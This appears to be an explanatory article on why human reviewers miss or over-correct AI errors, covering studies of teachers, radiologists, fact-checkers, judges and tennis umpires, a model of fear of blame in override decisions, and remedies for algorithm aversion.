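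### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to each re-mark one piece of student work. The work had five parts, and a list on the screen showed which parts were right. An earlier grader had given it 5 out of 10. This was too harsh in one version, where four parts were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one part was right and the fair mark was 2. Teachers read that the earlier grader was either a colleague or an AI grading system. The researchers had set the earlier mark themselves, so within each version only the grader's label differed.

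They then measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one.

| First mark | Average gap, colleague | Average gap, AI | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 instead of 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22 percent larger for harsh marks. That figure uses the adjusted difference, 0.302 points in their text and 0.300 in their results table. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. The adjustment accounts for teacher characteristics such as subject, county, age and experience. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so adjusting should mostly make the estimate more precise. It is a little worrying that adjusting also increased the estimate by about half.

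Assuming nobody went past the fair mark, teachers raised the harsh 5 to an average of 6.6 when it was labelled as a colleague's and 6.4 when it was labelled as an AI's. Under both labels, they corrected only about half of this error, even though the list made it obvious, and even less of the lenient error. Most of the failure to correct the marks therefore had nothing to do with the AI label.

Teachers corrected lenient marks about equally under the two labels, but the interval for that comparison includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed all the teachers together. The separate estimates are weaker evidence of a difference, because they differ by 0.41 points with a standard error of about 0.28 if we treat them as independent.

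The research plan is another reason for caution. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered an experiment with 600 teachers, half for each label, and planned to measure how close teachers stayed to the first grader's mark. The public part of the plan includes no split between harsh and lenient marks, although the non-public part may. Pooling the two versions gives a raw label effect of only about 0.04 points, because the difference for lenient marks cancels most of the difference for harsh ones.

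The experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one, because every first mark was wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) plan a follow-up trial, described in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### Did the teachers think the AI was more able?

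After marking the work, teachers rated the initial grader from −5 to 5 on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the grader's reasons. They generally rated the AI lower than the colleague. Yet Goulas and colleagues conclude that perceived ability explains about 73 percent of the extra deference to harsh AI marks.

These two claims are hard to reconcile. The 73 percent comes from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the AI label's effect on perceived ability by perceived ability's effect on the gap. For harsh marks the product is positive (0.218), so the two effects must have the same sign. If teachers thought the AI less able, both effects are negative, and teachers who thought the grader more able corrected its harsh mark more, which is the opposite of deferring to ability. If teachers did defer to ability, they must have thought the AI more able than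 the colleague, but on average they did not rate it as more able.

Generosity could produce this pattern even if teachers didn't defer to the grader. A generous teacher may give high marks to students and high ratings to graders. Her high marks would narrow the gap when the fair mark is 8 and widen it when the fair mark is 2. This would explain why teachers who rated the grader more highly also left larger gaps in the lenient version. The researchers adjusted for how generously each teacher had marked a practice exercise, but one exercise is a rough measure of generosity.

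Teachers also gave the ratings after marking, so they may partly have been justifying a decision they had already made. By the same method, perceived responsibility accounts for another 47 percent of the effect, which brings the total to 120 percent, so the explanations overlap.

Teachers rated the AI about the same whether its mark was harsh or lenient, but they rated the colleague lower when the mark was harsh, which narrowed the difference between the two. This doesn't fit Goulas and colleagues' suggestion that a harsh mark makes the grader seem more competent. Perhaps teachers disapproved of a harsh colleague and corrected him more firmly, much as customers and employees in other studies resented bad news more from a person than from an AI. That explanation is also uncertain, because perceived fairness explained almost none of the effect. Teachers may also have feared blame for overriding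 the AI, but the researchers did not measure this.

Teachers left more of the AI's harsh errors uncorrected even though they were not enthusiastic about AI grading. Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03 on the same scale from −5 to 5. One teacher asked whether an AI could take into account that a student had been ill.

The label effect on harsh marks was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers confident with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). It was small and not significant among their counterparts. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to assume that teachers who are confident with technology will be the best at checking its output.

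### Why the direction of an error matters

If a reviewer catches half of an unbiased grader's errors, lenient and harsh alike, the grades stay unbiased because the remaining errors still partly cancel out in an average. If she catches the lenient errors but misses the harsh ones, the remaining errors add up and her review makes the grades too harsh on average.

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 marks, of which 800 are right, 100 are 3 points too low and 100 are 3 points too high. Suppose also that they leave the right marks alone and correct the wrong ones by as much as the Greek teachers did on average. The table shows how many points students have lost or gained in total.

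| | Before review | After review, colleague label | After review, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 marks that began too low | −300 | −138 | −158 |
| 100 marks that began too high | +300 | +193 | +181 |
| All 1,000 marks | 0 | +55 | +23 |

With the AI label, students whose work was undermarked lose another 20 points. The average over all 1,000 marks is nevertheless closer to fair, because the extra harshness cancels some of the leniency that reviewers left in place. Points that another student didn't earn do not help a student who deserved 8 and got 6.4, so a headteacher who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that teachers review better when they think an AI did the marking.

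The harm is greater if the grader tends to mark too harshly. If all 200 wrong marks start out 3 points too low, students end up 277 points short in total with the colleague label and 317 with the AI label. Equally harsh software could also mark every class in the country, whereas a colleague may mark only a few. It could undervalue the same student's way of writing all year, so his losses would not average out.

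Schools therefore need to know which errors their reviewers miss as well as how many. The same is true of flood warnings, because people may die if a reviewer fails to catch a missed flood, while an uncorrected false alarm disturbs residents' sleep.

### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

The teachers were reviewing a grader that was always wrong. When an AI is usually right, reviewers can lose accuracy by relying on it too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists who estimated the chance that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions or both.

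The AI was an academic system called CheXpert, trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

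To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for the final probability $p$ that a radiologist gives:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E_{\text{AI}} + d\,E_{\text{own}}$$

$E_{\text{own}}$ is the radiologist's belief before seeing the AI's prediction, in log odds, and $E_{\text{AI}}$ is the strength of the AI's evidence on the same scale. An ideal radiologist would have $b = d = 1$ and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

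An invented case shows how these two errors combine. A condition affects 10 percent of patients. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance at 80 percent, and the AI then predicts 40 percent. Since 40 percent is well above 10, the prediction looks like evidence for the condition and multiplies the odds by six. If it were independent of her own reading, she should go up to 96 percent. But if the AI usually gives a figure well above 40 when an X-ray looks this alarming to a radiologist, its prediction is mildly reassuring, and she should go below 80. If she followed the estimated weights, she would go up to 84.

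Giving the AI too little weight protects her here, because full weight would take her further in the wrong direction. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their errors worse in such cases, which made up 22.5 percent of assessments. In these, treating the two sources as independent led in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less accurate on average.

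The experiment doesn't show whether the label had an effect, because all the predictions carried the same label. Few radiologists seem to have disliked the AI, since only 16 percent thought it was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists used the predictions, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. CheXpert dates from 2019, so the best division of work may be different with a newer system.

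### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) recruited reviewers online to judge whether statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-4o of the chance that each statement was true. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it.

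People can underreact like this because they underestimate the AI's accuracy or overestimate their own. Suppose a fact-checker starts with no opinion about whether a statement is true. Her own research, taken alone, makes it 80 percent likely to be true. The AI's answer, which is independent of her research, would alone make it either 80 percent likely to be false or 80 percent likely to be true. The table shows how likely she should think the statement is to be true, and how likely she would think it is if she made either mistake.

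| | AI disagrees with her | AI agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 50% | 94% |
| Gives the AI's evidence half weight | 67% | 89% |
| Counts her own evidence one and a half times | 67% | 97% |

Underrating the AI and overrating oneself lead to the same answer when the AI disagrees, and an observer might attribute both to algorithm aversion. When the AI agrees, someone who underrates it is not confident enough, while someone who overrates herself is too confident.

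Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the fact-checkers erred almost entirely by putting too much weight on their own information, and that they responded to the AI about as much as they should have. The radiologists gave their own information roughly the right weight and the AI's too little. The difference may come from professional training. The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after every statement, which gave them a chance to learn how good the AI was, though they apparently remained overconfident in themselves.

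This kind of overconfidence isn't a reaction to the AI label, so replacing the AI with a person might not make fact-checkers more accurate. But the experiment didn't test this, because it had no human adviser.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their information. The best arrangement the researchers found was to let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and pass the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those statements made little difference. The researchers also calculated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, people would still handle some of the statements but would make the results only negligibly more accurate than the AI's alone.

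These results are consistent with the Greek experiment, because a reviewer who moves partway towards every output will seem gullible when the outputs are wrong and stubborn when they are right. If the teachers' first thought was the fair mark of 8, they gave the wrong 5 a weight of 0.46 when it came from a colleague and 0.53 when it came from an AI. With a grader that was always right, teachers using the same weights would have lost about half the benefit of its help.

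### Attitudes to AI and missed errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied which reviewers miss errors. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves. After three opening tables, each person checked seven more, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

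A week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered a survey about AI. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more of the correct figures. This was still true after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

The sceptics' advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a sceptic misses 30 percent of wrong figures and rejects 30 percent of right ones, while an enthusiast misses 40 percent and rejects 20 percent. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic makes slightly fewer mistakes, 2.1 on average against 2.2. With 50 wrong figures in 1,000, the sceptic makes 300 mistakes and the enthusiast 210. The sceptic still misses fewer of the AI's errors, 15 against 20, so she may be the better choice if a missed error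 would do serious harm.

The experiment didn't randomly assign people's attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may have made them careful. All the figures were labelled as AI, so the result doesn't show an effect of the label, but it fits the larger label effect among technology-confident teachers in Greece.

Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no significant difference to how people handled the rest. People had to spot these errors for themselves, which may explain the apparent conflict with the experiments in which one visible error damaged trust. Jones and colleagues likewise found that an adviser's record mattered only when people learned the correct answers.

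The kind of error mattered far more, because reviewers can't correct mistakes they don't understand. People caught 82 percent of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31 percent. One figure was right for a technical reason that few people knew, and only 21 percent accepted it.

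Effort also mattered. Some people had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while accepting a figure took a single click. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so the extra work changed the kind of errors they made, as a label effect would, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

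Beck and colleagues point out that developers often use checked data like this to train the next AI system. If reviewers let one kind of error through, the next system may learn to make it.

### When the judge is an AI

Developers increasingly ask one AI model to assess the work of others. Like people, AI models can treat a source differently because of its label. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight language models in 2024, adapting experiments designed for people, including those of Dietvorst and colleagues.

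The researchers first asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. All eight rated the human higher, by averages of 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One source had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. When the models had to bet $100 on one of them, most favoured the algorithm, even in many cases where the human had the better record.

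In January 2026 the researchers repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the chance that a model bets on the better source in a typical task, calculated from their regression estimates.

| Models | Algorithm is better | Human is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 78% | 31% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 97% | 68% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 98% | 93% |
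| Larger models, 2026 | Over 99% | 96% |

The bias in betting had almost disappeared by 2026, and the remaining bias was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). The newer models' stated trust had moved in the opposite direction. Their average ratings of humans and algorithms were now close, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. A developer could therefore have inferred little about a newer model's bias from measuring its predecessor's in 2024.

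The label probably caused the bias in the 2024 bets. When the researchers called both sources algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either. But the models were choosing between two sources whose records they could see, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would leave a wrong mark uncorrected because it came from an AI. Bo and colleagues could test this by giving a model the Greek exercise twice, changing only the label and starting a new conversation each time. The model would then have no record of its first answer, whereas a teacher might remember hers.

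## How fear of blame affects the decision to override an AI

A reviewer can think that an AI is probably wrong and approve its output anyway. If she overrides it and it turns out to have been right, the mistake is hers alone. If she approves it and it turns out to be wrong, she can at least say that she followed the software. The argument that fear of blame distorts review has three premises:

1. Reviewers expect other people to blame them for some errors.
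2. They expect different amounts of blame for following a wrong AI and for overriding a right one.
3. They try to avoid blame as well as errors.

If all three are true, reviewers will override an AI too rarely or too often, even if they know exactly how likely it is to be wrong.

### The override threshold

Suppose an AI forecasts either a flood or a dry night, and a mayor can follow the forecast or do the opposite. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, and assume for now that every error does the same harm, $L$. If the mayor follows a wrong forecast she also suffers blame $F$, and if she overrides a right one she suffers blame $V$. Her expected costs are

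$$\text{following: } q(L+F) \qquad \text{overriding: } (1-q)(L+V)$$

Overriding costs her less when

$$q > \frac{L+V}{2L+F+V}$$

If she expects no blame, or equal blame either way, the threshold is 0.5 and she makes as few errors as possible. Unequal blame moves the threshold, as in these invented examples, where $L = 10$.

| | $F$ | $V$ | Overrides when $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blame for overriding wrongly | 2 | 10 | 0.625 |
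| Equal blame | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| More blame for following wrongly | 10 | 2 | 0.375 |

The top row could describe a mayor whose AI warns of a flood. If she ignores a correct warning, the town will never forgive her, but a needless evacuation on the AI's advice would only be embarrassing. So she evacuates even when she thinks the warning has a 60 percent chance of being wrong. If her estimate is right, this defensive deference leads to 60 errors in 100 such cases, instead of the 40 she would make by ignoring the warnings.

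The bottom row could describe the same mayor when the AI forecasts a dry night. If she trusts it and the river floods, people will ask why she left the decision to a computer. She therefore evacuates when the forecast has only a 40 percent chance of being wrong, which is defensive overriding, and again makes 60 errors in 100 instead of 40. The same fear of an unannounced flood leads her to follow the AI too often when it predicts a flood and override it too often when it predicts a dry night.

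The distortion is smaller if she cares more about the harm. With $L = 100$ and the blame values in the top row, the threshold is 0.52, compared with 0.83 if she cared only about blame.

But a threshold can differ from 0.5 for reasons other than fear. If a missed flood does four times as much harm as a needless evacuation, a mayor who ignores blame should override a forecast of no flood once it has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the error, so $F$ and $V$ should be read as the blame for an error multiplied by the chance of discovery.

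### How mock jurors judge doctors

Researchers can use medical liability cases to test whether outsiders assign different blame for following an AI's advice and for overriding it when harm follows. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less liability.

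In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts commonly leave the decision to a jury.

| Who judged | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
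|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The published figure for German doctors judging an accepted unusual dose is 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups judged a doctor who wrongly rejected the advice more harshly than one who wrongly accepted it. In the model's terms, $V$ was larger than $F$. But a doctor who rejects the standard dose goes against ordinary medical practice as well as the AI. Averaging over both kinds of advice separates the effect of following the AI from the effect of giving the standard dose. In 2020, following the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points and giving the standard dose raised it by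 0.68. In the American sample three years later, the figures were 0.42 and 0.29.

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor had to choose between following the AI and following ordinary practice. The 2020 participants slightly preferred the doctor who followed the AI, while the newer groups showed no significant preference. So a doctor has a legal reason to accept conventional advice from an AI, but little legal reason to either accept or reject unconventional advice.

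These experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether the protection comes from the AI label. A doctor who followed a senior colleague's advice might be protected from blame just as much.

Radiologists may face a larger penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some participants read nothing about AI, and others read that an AI had either missed the problem too or found it. When the AI had found it, 72.9 percent held the radiologist liable, according to AZmed, a radiology AI company.

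AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to blame the radiologist for missing an abnormality when the AI had detected it, but that this tendency weakened when they learned the AI's error rates. That makes sense, because a radiologist has a better excuse for dismissing an alert if the system often raises false ones.

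A 2026 follow-up kept the AI's alert and the radiologist's mistake the same but varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 53 percent for one who read it twice. The second reading therefore reduced $V$ even though it didn't help the patient.

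Every radiologist in these cases missed something, so the results don't show how much jurors would blame one who believed a false alert and sent a healthy patient for an unnecessary operation. That blame is $F$ for an AI that raises alarms, and without knowing it we can't say what a radiologist's threshold for dismissing an alert would be.

There is some evidence that the AI label itself reduces $F$. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which people treated someone who had delegated a task more leniently when a machine failed at it than when a human did. This may not apply to reviewers, who have a chance to catch the mistake, unlike someone who hands over a task completely. A reviewer could also end up in the moral crumple zone, taking blame for a system she barely controls, which would make $F$ large.

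### Do reviewers expect to be blamed?

Jurors' views affect a reviewer's decision only if she anticipates them. The most direct evidence that reviewers do comes from the interviews with doctors in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. One psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Doctors also worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation. The interviews don't show whether they expected worse blame for following the AI or for overriding it.

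It is also unclear how common these worries are. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combines four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents raised concerns about who is accountable when an AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis. The share ranged from 12 percent in one survey to 85 percent in another.

Radiologists seem to expect to bear much of the responsibility for AI errors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm caused by an AI system, and another 41 percent expected the radiologist and manufacturer to share responsibility. It also notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images. This makes it easier for a lawyer to discover that a radiologist dismissed a correct alert, which increases $V$.

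Some professionals appear to fear the opposite mistake of wrongly following an AI. Irlenbusch describes research by Allen and Choudhury (2022) in which experienced workers resisted an algorithm more because they felt more accountable for accepting bad advice. They may overestimate how much others would blame them, since the mock jurors never clearly penalised a doctor for following an AI, but reviewers still act on the blame they expect.

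Experiments that vary whether anyone is watching provide better evidence that expected blame changes decisions than interviews and surveys, which can't establish it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which people disregarded AI recommendations because they worried about what others would think, even though those opinions didn't affect their pay. In another, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

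These workers seem to have feared looking dependent on AI. Unlike fear of blame for an error, this fear applies even when the AI is right. In the model, it is a fixed penalty for following the AI. With $L = 10$ and no other blame, a penalty of 2 lowers the override threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, so this fear also produces defensive overriding.

In morally difficult decisions, people may instead want an AI to take the responsibility. Irlenbusch reports two experiments by Hüholt and Szech (2026) in which the decisions affected real donations. Participants delegated them to an AI more often than to another person. Being seen to rely on AI can therefore help or hurt people, depending on whether they want distance from an unpleasant choice or credit for their skill.

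### Tennis umpires under electronic review

Professional tennis shows how people's decisions change when a computer can publicly correct them. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and the camera system Hawk-Eye would show the crowd where the ball had landed. Umpires still made the first call without seeing its result. Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches played before Hawk-Eye review with 589 played with it. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in all of them, so the researchers could tell which first calls were wrong.

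Under review, umpires became more willing to call close balls in. They wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

A wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. It stops the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can argue with that decision too. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually just gives the point to the challenger. Almog and colleagues think umpires were trying to avoid wrong "out" calls because they lead to these arguments.

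Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, players got 34 percent of wrong "in" calls reversed under review, but only 22 percent of wrong "out" calls. An umpire trying only to avoid reversals would therefore have had reason to call more balls out, but umpires called more balls in. If fear of blame explains this shift, they must have minded a reversed "out" call at least about one and a half times as much as a reversed "in" call.

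Learning could also explain it. The table shows the mistakes umpires made per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, before any correction.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Without review, umpires made more wrong "out" calls than wrong "in" calls. Under review the two were almost equal, as we would expect if umpires had learned from public corrections that they were calling too many balls out. After a reversal, umpires also became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on close balls later in the match, especially if the reversed call had been "out". Either embarrassment or learning could explain this change.

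The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because the tournaments differed between the two periods. Almog and colleagues measure the shift as the difference between the change just outside the line and the change just inside it. This difference was 14.5 points across all the matches and 10.2 points in only the events played both with and without review. The smaller figure could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

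Tennis also reverses the usual roles, because the computer reviews the umpire. The study supports the premise that people change their decisions to avoid unpleasant corrections, but nobody in it decides whether to override an AI. It also can't show whether umpires would have reacted differently to a human reviewer. Almog and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found similar shifts in close decisions in baseball, where players can now challenge an umpire's calls electronically.

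### Bail judges given a recommendation

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. A scoring system, much simpler than modern AI, already classified each defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk, but didn't change how the system calculated risk.

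Judges granted release without money bail more often to low- and moderate-risk defendants when they received the recommendation. In a sample of about 131,000 cases, the rate rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so it should have changed nothing if judges use algorithms only for information.

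Part of this increase may have come from information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for this, she finds that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. This was an increase of only 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, because these defendants rarely got lenient bail before.

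Judges also became more lenient with people who were accused of minor offences and had no risk factors. These defendants were already obviously low risk, so judges would have learned little from a risk level.

Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges a defense against blame. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when she detains someone who would have behaved well. Before 2011, she could therefore expect blame only for mistaken releases. Afterwards, she could say that she had followed the state's recommendation.

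Deference may therefore have made some decisions better. Suppose a needless detention and a release that goes wrong each cause 10 units of harm, and the judge expects 10 units of blame for the release and none for the detention. If she weighs blame and harm equally, she will release people only if their chance of misconduct is below 33 percent. If the recommendation cuts the blame to 2, her limit rises to 45 percent, which is closer to the 50 percent that equal harms would justify. The recommendation would then have partly offset the existing distortion from fear of blame. Whether this happened in Kentucky depends on how harmful each error is, which people disagree about.

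Albright infers the role of blame from how judges' decisions changed and did not measure what the judges expected. She offers anecdotes, such as New York judges who said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed someone, a prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. In a newer summary of the work, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include consequences other than blame.

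Judges may, for instance, have respected the legislature's wishes. Before the law took effect, they knew a defendant's risk but not how much risk the state thought acceptable, which they learned from the recommendation. Recommendations that don't come from an algorithm can also have this effect. Albright cites research in which mistakes in calculating ordinary sentencing guidelines changed the sentences judges gave.

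### Effort, control and mistaken beliefs

A reviewer who wants to save effort can behave exactly like one who fears blame. Suppose she expects no blame, but overriding the AI means extra work that costs her as much as a harm of $E$. She will then override when

$$q > \frac{L+E}{2L}$$

With $L = 10$ and $E = 2.5$, the threshold is 0.625, the same as for the mayor who feared ignoring a correct flood warning. The reviewers who accepted more of an AI's figures when they had to type in a correction to reject one probably weren't afraid of being blamed.

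Effort is a less convincing explanation for the judges' and umpires' behavior. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone. Calling a ball in or out took the same effort before and after Hawk-Eye review was introduced.

People who override an AI to stay in control can also appear to be doing it to avoid blame. Irlenbusch cites experiments in which people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them.

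Reviewers can also misjudge how likely the AI is to be wrong. The radiologists who gave an AI's evidence too little weight would have overridden it too often even with no risk of a lawsuit. In the model, this mistake changes $q$, while blame changes the threshold. The Greek teachers who corrected a harsh mark less when it came from an AI could have done so for either reason.

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking reviewers how likely the AI is to be wrong before they decide. If a reviewer says 60 percent and approves the output anyway, something besides overestimating the AI must be influencing her. The researchers could then tell a random half of the reviewers that a supervisor will see any mistaken override, while keeping the work of overriding the same for everyone. If these reviewers approve more outputs they think are probably wrong than the other half do, fear of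 blame is the likely reason. Giving some reviewers the same outputs under a colleague's name would show whether they fear contradicting an AI more than contradicting a person.

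## Ways to reduce the distortion in human review

A reviewer may approve a wrong output because she defers to the AI, wants to avoid blame or wants to save herself work, and she may reject a correct one because she trusts her own judgment too much. These problems need different remedies, and a change that reduces one can make another worse. Researchers designed many of the best-known remedies to get people to use algorithms more. That helps when an algorithm is better than its users, but it doesn't help them notice the algorithm's errors.

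### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the percentiles of 20 high school students on a maths test. They told participants that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Among people who would have to use the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32 percent chose the model, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

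A second experiment with 816 people tested how much control people needed in order to choose the model. Among those who couldn't change its forecasts, 47 percent chose to use it, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively. People seem to want some control but hardly care how much. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

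Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did. They were not catching its mistakes. Someone who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can't correct one that is off by 30. A looser limit would allow larger corrections, but it would also let people make good forecasts worse, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments reduced accuracy.

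Letting people modify forecasts may not reduce the label effect either. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them. So if a town lets its mayor adjust every forecast slightly, her use of the software and of the meteorologist might rise by the same amount.

### More acceptance or more accuracy?

Research on remedies often measures success by whether people accept algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on interventions against algorithm aversion. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues' most promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful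 and describing the task as more objective.

Neither message indicates whether a particular output is wrong. Reducing reviewers' aversion to a better algorithm should make them more accurate on average, but they can also miss more of the AI's errors than before.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 90 of them right. She rejects 20 percent of the right ones and accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones, which makes 18 needless rejections and 4 missed errors. A campaign then makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any output. She now makes 9 needless rejections and misses 5 errors, so her mistakes fall from 22 to 14. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, total harm rises from 58 to 59 units. The campaign would still look successful in a study that measured only acceptance or only overall accuracy.

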